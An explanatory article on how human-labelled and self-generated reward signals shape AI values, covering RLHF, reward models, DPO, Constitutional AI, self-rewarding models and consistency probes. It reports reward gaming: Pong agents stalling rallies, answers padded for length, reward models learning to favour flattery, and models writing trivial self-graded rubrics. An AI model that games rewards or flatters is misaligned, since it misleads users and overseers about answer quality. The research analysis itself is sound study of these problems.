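# Human-labelled and self-generated reward signals for shaping the values of AI models: cost, gaming and generalisation

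## What is a reward signal, and how do human labels become one?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they fit the model to a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to behave as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name and then runs on into senators, treaty amendments and fragments of calendar entries. Tülu 3 405B, which also went through the later stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

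Developers also use these later stages, known as post-training, to give a model values such as honesty or a reluctance to help people do harm. Much of that work uses a reward, a number assigned to each answer that the model is trained to increase. One way to produce this number is to ask people, many thousands of times, which of two answers is better, and to train a second model to predict their verdicts. The prediction then serves as a human-labelled signal. The alternative is a self-generated signal, a reward or label that the model or a copy of it produces without human labels for the individual answers. A model might judge its own answers, or earn reward for being consistent or confident. The choice affects cost, how easily a model can raise the number without behaving any better, and whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. Many self-generated signals reuse methods developed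 for human-labelled ones, so it helps to understand those methods first.

### A stand-in for what people want

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a reward, and changes so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. For a language model, the action is a whole answer y to a prompt x. The agent is the policy, written π(y | x), which is the model in training treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. If someone shows the model a weak poem and asks for an opinion, the policy might put 30% of its probability on answers that praise the poem and 70% on answers that criticise it. Training on a reward changes those shares. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that many methods treat each prompt as a separate problem with one answer and one score. These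 methods leave out the long chains of actions that reinforcement learning has to handle in games and robotics.

In classical reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is hard, using the example of a robot that helps around the house, whose success is difficult to capture in a formula. For a few language tasks, a program can check the output by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running tests on a piece of code. Lambert describes training on such verifiable rewards as the newest type of post-training. No such program exists for honesty and harmlessness, so a reward for them is a stand-in for what people want, or in Lambert's phrase "at best a proxy objective". Much of the evidence on self-generated signals comes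 from mathematics and code, where a researcher can easily check whether a rising reward means better answers. For values, that check depends on human judgement.

A reward signal is a stand-in for what its designers want to encourage, so a model can sometimes raise the measured reward without doing what they wanted. This is reward gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early because quitting avoided negative rewards. Similarly, if annotators tend to like long answers, a language model can raise its reward by padding.

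Distribution shift, a separate problem from gaming, is a difference between the situations a model sees in training and those it encounters later. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level towards a coin. When researchers moved the coin in later tests, the agent often ran to the end of the level and ignored it. The reward was not necessarily at fault. In the training levels, a policy that had learned either "get the coin" or "reach the end" would have scored well, so the agent did not have to distinguish between them. A better reward fixes gaming but would not have helped here, where the remedy is more varied training.

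In practice the two are hard to tell apart, as Ji and colleagues admit. A model trained to be harmless might still give a detailed, dangerous answer. If that answer would have scored low under the training reward, the model has failed to generalise its training to a new case. If annotators had been rating such answers highly for helpfulness, the model is doing what it was rewarded for.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

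According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced "preference-based reinforcement learning", which replaces a hand-written reward with human comparisons, in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this work with deep neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the one they preferred. A network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on those predictions. The human feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, which would have been awkward to specify in a formula, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

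The same experiments produced an early case of gaming. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training and then left the learned reward fixed. Agents playing Pong, the table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Human error did not cause this, because the comparisons came from a program with access to the true game score. The learned reward had captured part of the goal from early play, but the agent's policy then changed, causing a distribution shift to a style of play that the comparisons did not cover. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should keep supplying comparisons while the agent learns.

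*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and published 64,832 human comparisons. Annotators preferred the summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on human feedback also wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced their advantage by about five percentage points.

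In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the procedure to values in the ordinary sense by training OpenAI's InstructGPT models to be helpful, honest and harmless across a broad mix of requests. Annotators preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. They produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. The procedure became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It once dominated post-training and is now, according to Lambert, one component of it, alongside imitation of good answers and training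 on verifiable rewards.

### From labels to scores

Before collecting comparisons, developers usually train the base model to imitate answers that people wrote, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this. Imitation alone is not enough to teach values because, as Liu and colleagues observe, properties such as harmlessness or tone rarely have one correct answer to copy, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent absolute scores.

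The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking was broken into pairs, so four answers yielded 6 pairs and nine yielded 36. Each pair becomes a preference label, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator judged better.

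What a label means depends on what the annotators were told to look for. During training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful, because doing otherwise required design decisions they wanted to postpone. In the final evaluation, they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the team really cared about. The reward therefore encoded a somewhat different ordering of values from the one used to judge the result. Annotators also disagreed with each other at times, and any two gave the same verdict 72.6% of the time.

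The next step turns labels into a reward model, a model trained on preference labels to give any answer a numerical score. A common recipe takes a copy of the fine-tuned language model, removes the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next piece of text, and puts in its place a layer that outputs a single number r(x, y). Nobody has told the model what the number for any answer should be. It has only verdicts on pairs, and a formula must connect the two. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

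P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to turn the gap between two players' ratings into the chance that one beats the other.

Go back to the weak poem. Suppose the reward model scores an answer full of praise at 1.2 and an honest criticism at 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the praise. Training compares this prediction with the actual label through a loss, a number that measures how badly the prediction did. If y_w is the answer the annotator chose and y_l the one they turned down, then

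loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

with the natural logarithm. If the annotator did prefer the praise, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator preferred the criticism, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to bring down the average loss over all pairs, which pulls the scores of chosen answers up and the scores of rejected ones down, and pulls hardest where the prediction was most wrong.

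The formula uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the labels as well as 1.2 and 0.2, so developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their own annotators averaged zero. A high score is therefore only an estimate that the people who supplied the labels would prefer an answer to lower-scoring answers to the same prompt.

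That opinion can be a poor guide to the value a developer had in mind. Imagine that a large number of annotators compare the flattering answer with the honest one and 73% choose flattery. Call the score difference d. The average loss is

−0.73 · log σ(d) − 0.27 · log(1 − σ(d))

and it is smallest where σ(d) equals 0.73, that is, where d = log(0.73/0.27), or almost exactly 1. A reward model that treats the answers as equals pays an average loss of 0.69. With a gap of one point it pays 0.58, and with a gap of two points the figure climbs back to 0.67. So the reward model learns to score flattery one point higher, and by the standard of its training it is right to. The labels contain no trace of why annotators chose as they did, and no amount of further data from the same annotators would close the gap.

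The score also leaves out how preferences vary between annotators. The 73% could come from a population in which everybody mildly prefers praise, or from one in which 73% always want praise and 27% always want candour, and the fitted gap would be the same. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard formula assumes all annotators share one underlying preference, when real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. Some variants estimate how reliable each annotator is, or fit separate rewards to separate groups. Christiano and colleagues made a cruder correction by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which raises the gap implied by a 73% majority from 1 to about 1.13. None of these refinements settles whose preferences the reward ought to represent. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific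 group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to human values at large. Those preferences were at least not wholly idiosyncratic, since reward models fitted to four-fifths of the annotators predicted the verdicts of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the annotators they had learned from.

### From scores to behaviour

With a reward model in hand, developers can let the policy write answers to new prompts, score them automatically and reinforce the ones that score well. If they did only that, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore includes a KL penalty, a term that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting distribution:

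maximise  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. In the second, π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's answers. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that are rare under the reference. Developers choose the coefficient β, which sets how strongly the divergence is penalised.

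Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores deserve little trust on other answers, and the Pong agents are an example of what can happen when a policy moves outside the training data. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the policy is optimised so strongly for an imperfect reward that the reward stops tracking quality.

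The objective has an exact solution. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging turns it into β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on the policy, and a divergence is never below zero, so the best the policy can do is to make the divergence vanish by becoming π*. Hence the usual shorthand, π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). In words, the ideal policy takes the starting model and multiplies the probability of every answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

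In the poem example, suppose the flattering and honest answers start out equally likely and the reward model scores flattery one point higher. With β at 1, flattery becomes e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as honesty, so the policy flatters 73% of the time, which matches the share of annotators who preferred flattery. With β at 0.5, it flatters 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, and the model almost never gives the honest answer, even though more than a quarter of the annotators preferred it and there is no error in the labels or the reward model. The starting probabilities also matter. An answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance under the reference model needs a lead of about 6.9β points to become as likely as an alternative that starts with nearly all the remaining probability.

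In practice, training only approaches this solution, because nobody can compute Z, which sums over every possible answer. Developers instead sample answers and improve the policy gradually, traditionally with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits the size of each update. This works but is laborious, since they have to keep several models running and generate fresh answers throughout.

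Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They read the solution backwards. If the ideal policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the ideal policy: r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. The awkward constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

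loss = −log σ(β · log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β · log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])

Training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. It uses a fixed set of labelled pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling loop. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues matched or beat the older procedure. Related methods followed, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers three of them, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, alongside DPO. DPO reduces the engineering work, but it needs preference labels as much as the older procedure did and rests on the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so if the labels favour flattery, the policy learns to flatter. Liu and colleagues add that an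 explicit reward model can still be the better choice when labels are scarce or the assumed form of the preferences is wrong.

### Where the information about values enters

For the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored every answer. A model therefore does the scoring in human-labelled training, as it does in much self-generated training. The two methods differ in where that model got its information about what is good.

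With human-labelled signals, people judge one pair of answers at a time. This is slow, but it lets them express judgements they could not put into a rule, along with tastes they might disown if somebody pointed them out. People can provide less input by writing down the values once, as a short set of principles called a constitution, which a model then applies to each pair of answers. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as weak human supervision through a text rubric. People write perhaps a page, and its wording affects every label. They can supply even less, such as a prompt that asks which of two answers is more helpful and harmless and leaves the model to decide what those words mean.

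At the far end, the pretraining text is almost the only source. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*) had a base model label pairs of answers by searching for a set of labels that fit together, then trained the model on those labels. This approach, called unsupervised elicitation, uses the model's own labels to bring out a concept it already holds. The premise is that a model which has read enough human writing has already learned what people mean by truthful or helpful. Rewards based on a model's confidence or consistency are also near this end, and some of them involve no mention of values.

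Methods that use no human labels still depend on human input. To train a chat assistant, Wen and colleagues gave the model 5,000 pairs of answers and had it judge the claim that one was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. People chose those three adjectives and, in the researchers' tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, supplied the rule that A cannot be both better and worse than B. People also wrote most of the text from which the base model learned what the adjectives mean. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical treatment of methods of this type, therefore classes the search for coherent labels as unsupervised but the overall method, within the full training pipeline, as semi-supervised.

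An experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how much the method depends on what the model learned in pretraining. They invented a user who likes poems that mention the sun, built pairs in which exactly one poem did so, and asked the model only which poem was better. As they expected, the method did no better than chance. The model could not have learned this user's taste from its pretraining text, but it could have learned it from a modest number of human labels. The case is artificial, but a company's policy on medical advice, or a community's sense of what counts as an insult, may be more like this user's taste than like common notions of honesty.

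Human labels can also affect a supposedly label-free signal through the judge model's earlier training. Wen and colleagues started from base models, which have had no preference training, but many other setups use a finished chat model as the judge. Llama 2's chat versions, Wen and colleagues note, were trained on nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgements. When a model like that grades its own answers, the signal counts as self-generated because no person labels the individual answers. But the grades still reflect what the model learned from earlier annotators, possibly including their weakness for flattery.

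When the judge is a different, stronger model, its labels are not strictly self-generated, because they bring in knowledge and preferences that the policy never had. Training on them is closer to distillation, which means teaching one model to imitate another. Wen and colleagues treat it that way, using labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o as a baseline to compare with their own method. Published work often uses "AI feedback" for both self-generated labels and labels from a stronger model. A weak model that improves under a strong judge may have learned a great deal from the judge, so its improvement is not evidence that it could have improved using only its own signals.

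## How does a model that judges its own answers supply a reward?

A language model can replace a human annotator. It is shown two answers and asked which is better, and its choice is recorded as a preference label. The later steps, from the reward model to the KL penalty, can stay the same. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this method to train an assistant at the AI company Anthropic to be harmless without any human labels of harm. They wrote a short list of principles and a few examples of the format, and the model provided the rest of the supervision for harmlessness. They kept human labels for helpfulness. They started with a model trained on human labels only to be helpful, so it readily complied with harmful requests.

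### Critique and revision

In the first stage, Bai and colleagues gave this model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of them and a model had written another 140,335. In one example, the prompt was a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify ways in which its answer was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". It wrote that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. When told to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model advised against the idea.

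At this stage, a principle is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 pairs. Most concern harm in general, but one is about whether the answer suits young children and another is about whether a sensitive friend or therapist might have given it. The model critiqued and revised its answer to each prompt four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the prompts and revised answers, leaving out the critiques and mixing in ordinary helpful answers.

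This stage is meant to give reinforcement learning a better starting distribution, and it uses no reward itself. A better start helps because an answer that the starting model very rarely gives will become common only if its reward is much higher than that of other answers.

The critiques may matter less than they appear to. Bai and colleagues found that many were inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were still generally less harmful. In large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well, and the researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. The random draw of principles also affected the revisions. In one example, about stealing from a grocery shop, the fourth critique was that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the fourth revision dropped the point that theft is illegal.

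### Turning a judgement into a label

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a base model judges them. The judge's prompt contains the conversation, one principle, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and the opening words of a reply. Bai and colleagues read off the probability the judge gave to each letter as the next piece of text, so it didn't need to write out a verdict. There are again 16 principles, but here they are instructions for choosing between answers. One is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

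Suppose the judge uses that principle to compare two answers to the wifi request. Answer A names the app, and answer B declines and explains why. The judge gives a probability of 0.12 to the letter A and 0.48 to the letter B, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other continuations. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives 0.2 and 0.8. These two numbers are a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that the judge preferred B.

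The order of the answers can affect the judge's scores. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) therefore had the judge score every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the two results. If the refusal got 0.8 in the first order and 0.6 in the reversed order, its share of the final label would be 0.7.

The reward model then trains on the soft label. With d as the score of the refusal minus the score of the harmful answer, the loss for this pair is

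−0.7 · log σ(d) − 0.3 · log(1 − σ(d))

which is smallest at d = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. That is the gap the reward model would learn if 70% of a large group of annotators had chosen the refusal. One judge's probability therefore has the same effect as a split vote, although it reflects the judge's uncertainty and not disagreement among people. A hard label sets no such target, because the loss for the pair keeps falling as the gap grows.

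Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. They suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning verdicts given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Large models judged a test set of 438 comparisons more accurately when they reasoned in writing before choosing, but their probabilities became less well calibrated. The written reasoning usually named a winner, which pushed the probability of one answer close to 1.

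To fix this, Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside the range from 40% to 60% to the nearer limit. In the wifi example, a judge that reaches 99% after reasoning would imply a gap in score of 4.6, and clamping reduces this to 0.41. The reduction matters because the ideal policy depends exponentially on the gap. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.41 makes the refusal about 58 times as likely as the harmful answer. A gap of 0.85 makes it about 4,800 times as likely, and for a gap of 4.6 the ratio has 20 digits. Bai and colleagues found that models trained without clamping gave more extreme responses. However, clamping gives nearly every pair the same mild label, whether one answer is slightly worse than the other or appalling.

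### With and without a reward model

Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by the judge and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. They then ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF, and named the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

Developers can change the reward by editing a sentence, which is a practical advantage over human labels. The company's earlier annotators had rewarded evasive replies to sensitive questions, and correcting that with human feedback would have meant collecting new labels. When models trained on AI feedback became too harsh or preachy, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage this. The answers seemed to improve, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

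A fixed reward model goes stale as the policy changes, as the Pong experiment showed. Lee and colleagues avoided this with a variant in which the judge scores each new answer directly during training. The prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10, and the score is the average over the probabilities the judge gives to each number:

s(y | x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10

If a judge assigns probabilities of 0.3 to a score of 7, 0.5 to 8 and 0.2 to 9, the final score is the weighted average, 7.9. Lee and colleagues then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1 and used them as the reward.

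In Lee and colleagues' main experiments, the judge was a much larger version of Google's PaLM 2 than the policy, so some of the gains may come from distillation. Two further tests come closer to a self-generated signal. On summarisation, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the supervised fine-tuned model's 68% of the time when the judge was the same size as the policy, and 71% of the time with the large judge. On helpful dialogue, the same model served as the judge and the starting policy, with direct scoring, and people preferred the trained policy's answers 66% of the time. That model had already been through instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Helpfulness is a value of a kind, but this test did not cover honesty under pressure or refusing harmful requests.

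### One model that answers, scores and retrains

Lee and colleagues' judge stayed the same while the policy improved. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to answer prompts and to judge the answers, so training could change the judge too. They started with the base version of Llama 2 70B and two small datasets from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. They trained the model to follow instructions on 3,200 prompts with good answers, and to judge on 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the gradings, but they kept only those that ranked the answers as people had.

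In each round, the model writes four answers to each new prompt and scores every answer out of 5 three times. Yuan and colleagues average the scores, pair the best answer with the worst, and discard the pair if the scores are equal. Training on these pairs with DPO produces the next model, which writes and scores the answers for the next round. They also tried training on the good answers alone, but this did not help.

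| Model | Data added at this step | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings of pairs | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Human-written answers and filtered gradings | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 3,964 pairs scored by M1 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 6,942 pairs scored by M2 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

GPT-4 judged the answers used to calculate the win rates, on a standard set of 805 prompts. In direct comparisons, M2 beat M1 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5%, with the rest tied. The answers more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the advantage. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts also favoured the later models. The gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% for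 M1 to 57.7% for M3. Yuan and colleagues took this to mean that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

The model also became a slightly better judge without further grading examples. Before it saw any grading examples, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. The filtered examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding added three percentage points. Most of the improvement in judging therefore came from examples that human rankings had selected. Agreement also depended on the wording of the scoring prompt. With another five-point prompt, which described each score as a separate grade of quality, the model agreed with people only 26.6% of the time before it saw any grading examples.

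Yuan and colleagues also used other models in the main experiments. Llama 2-Chat, a finished chat model, wrote the new prompts, and they used judgements from Anthropic's Claude 2 to decide when to stop each round of training. The scoring prompt awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise but doesn't mention honesty or harm, and the researchers ran no safety evaluation. Their results therefore show that a model can raise its own helpfulness over two rounds, but not whether it can do the same for other values.

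"Self-rewarding" can also refer to a different signal. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis of iterative training, defines the reward as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer. This measures the model's confidence in its answer, without judging the answer against any criteria.

### Learning principles without a judge

In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) kept the written principles but removed the judge. They assumed that a base model's answers already shift a little when a principle appears in the prompt, and their method, SAMI, trains the model to strengthen that connection. SAMI measures the connection by mutual information, which is how much knowing either the principle or the answer tells you about the other.

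First, a model writes a set of principles along with their opposites, which the researchers combine into short constitutions. The model in training answers the same query under each constitution. The researchers then compute how probable each answer is under every constitution and train the model to make an answer most probable under the one that produced it. For a query x, constitutions c₁ to c_C, and an answer y_j written under each c_j, they maximise the average over j of

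½ · { log[π(y_j | x, c_j) / mean_k π(y_k | x, c_j)] + log[π(y_j | x, c_j) / mean_k π(y_j | x, c_k)] }

where mean_k is an average over all C answers or constitutions. The first term compares the different answers under one constitution, and the second compares the different constitutions for one answer. Optimising the expression raises a lower bound on the mutual information, which is too hard to compute directly.

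Fränken and colleagues used two constitutions per query. If one asks for harmless answers and the other for the opposite, and a refusal is three times as probable under the first as under the second, the second term is log(3/2), or 0.41. The term would be zero if the refusal were equally probable under both, and it reaches its maximum, log 2 or 0.69, when the refusal is impossible under the second constitution.

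The main test used Mistral 7B, a small open base model, with principles written by Claude Opus. After three rounds, GPT-4 judged that the trained model's answers fitted the principles better than the base model's on 66% of helpfulness queries and 77% of harmlessness queries, after a correction for length. When asked how to pick a lock, the base model listed the tools, and the trained one suggested a locksmith. The trained model's win rates were lower against Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, at 54% and 57%. With 250 queries in each set, 54% is hard to tell from a tie, but the training was light. The researchers restarted from the base model in each round, so the final model was only six updates away from it. They kept the number of updates low instead of using a KL penalty, because longer training could end in "gibberish".

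SAMI's objective rewarded the model as much for following the constitutions that called for harmful content as for following the harmless ones. SAMI therefore makes a model more responsive to whatever principles are in its prompt, and the evaluation prompts asked for helpful and harmless answers. This responsiveness also helps explain why the effect carried over to new principles. When Fränken and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on 15 principles for writing summaries, such as talking like a pirate, its summaries beat the base model's 63% of the time on five principles it had not been trained on, and 60% of the time on the ones it had. The principles were mostly about style. People still had to choose which kinds of principle the model should learn, and which to put in the prompt afterwards.

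### Grading against a rubric

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves much to the judge's discretion. More recent work often gives the judge a rubric, which is a list of specific criteria to check. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025), the open model Qwen3-32B graded its own answers in 4,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark for which physicians supplied the criteria. The reward is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care and 3 for asking about other medicines, and deducts 4 for a wrong dose. An answer that advises urgent care but gets the dose wrong earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

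On 1,000 harder questions graded by GPT-4.1, the model's score rose from 0.147 to 0.500 when its current version did the grading in training, and to 0.446 when a frozen copy of the original model did. The answers became more complete but less concise and readable. These results are about medical answers, not values, and the training took a lot of human input, since each question came with 11 criteria on average. Training on machine-written questions and criteria produced smaller gains.

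Other researchers have the model write the criteria too. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model writes a rubric before it answers and earns reward for meeting it. Because the model could score well by setting trivial criteria, the reward also depends on how well the answer meets a reference rubric from an existing data set. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one method that derives criteria from expert answers or strong reference answers, and another that trains the rubric writer alongside the policy. When criteria are derived from expert answers, human judgement enters through those answers instead of hand-written criteria. Even a good rubric needs a judge that applies it reliably, and *MetaRubric* (2026) documents judges that give credit for content an answer does not contain.

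### Training character on the model's own writing

A model's own text can also shape its values without a score. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried to give small open models a consistent character, such as caring, sarcastic or committed to human flourishing. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, and revised the constitutions after testing early models.

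Training begins with preference pairs that need no judge. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, plays the character and supplies the preferred answer, and the model in training supplies the rejected one by answering without instructions. After DPO on these pairs, the model writes about itself in 10,000 responses to ten prompts and in 2,000 conversations where it plays both sides. One of the prompts asks for an encyclopaedia-style biography covering its beliefs and values. The researchers then fine-tune the model on all 12,000 texts to fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

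To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing its choice, then had a judge identify the trait. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training towards the same characters. The second figure reflects both stages of training, so it does not isolate the effect of the self-written text. The procedure also worked for a malicious character that gives harmful advice under the guise of help, so whether the character is good depends on the people who write the constitution.

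Anthropic now uses a similar approach on a larger scale. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude models use the constitution to write training data for later versions, including conversations where it might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The constitution has grown from a list of one-line principles to 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens, or pieces of text, by the count in *Constitutional adapters* (2026). Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives one reason for the extra explanation. It reports that training on examples of good behaviour was often not enough, and that teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others worked better.

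Such pipelines often mix self-generated data with a stronger model's judgement. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the researchers first trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written about a constitution. The model then answered questions with the constitution in its prompt. The researchers filtered out answers that broke the rules and trained the model to give the remaining answers without that prompt. In the last step, reinforcement learning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each of the model's answers against the constitution and supplied the reward. Claude models also wrote the questions about the constitution, so a good result from the full pipeline could owe as much to Claude as to gpt-oss-20b.

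## How can a reward be drawn from a model's consistency, confidence or activations?

When a model grades answers in words, any mistakes it makes go straight into the reward. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, gave two reasons to expect mistakes even from a model that has learned the truth. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please raters may write errors that the raters cannot detect. Several methods therefore do not simply accept a model's verdict on an answer. Some look for labels that fit together across many statements, and some reward answers that the model is confident in or keeps repeating. Others compute a score from activations, the numbers a network produces in its layers as it processes text.

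### A direction that flips under negation

A model's activations at one layer for a given piece of text are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. If true and false statements lie on opposite sides of some boundary in that space, a simple formula can tell them apart. Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for such a boundary without any labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be true answers to a clear question. Few properties other than truth satisfy this constraint.

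The researchers write out each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals?" followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". The most obvious difference between the two versions is the last word. To remove it, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. They then fit a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the statement is true:

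p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the adjusted list of activations for statement x, θ is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is again the logistic function. If x⁺ is the "Yes" version of a question and x⁻ the "No" version, the loss for that question is

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first part penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalises low confidence, since one of them should be close to 0. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" for the question about cats. The consistency part is 0.01 and the confidence part is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to every statement has a total of 0.25, all from the confidence part, while one that gives 0 to every statement has a total of 1, all from the consistency part. The total is zero only when one version gets 1 and the other gets 0.

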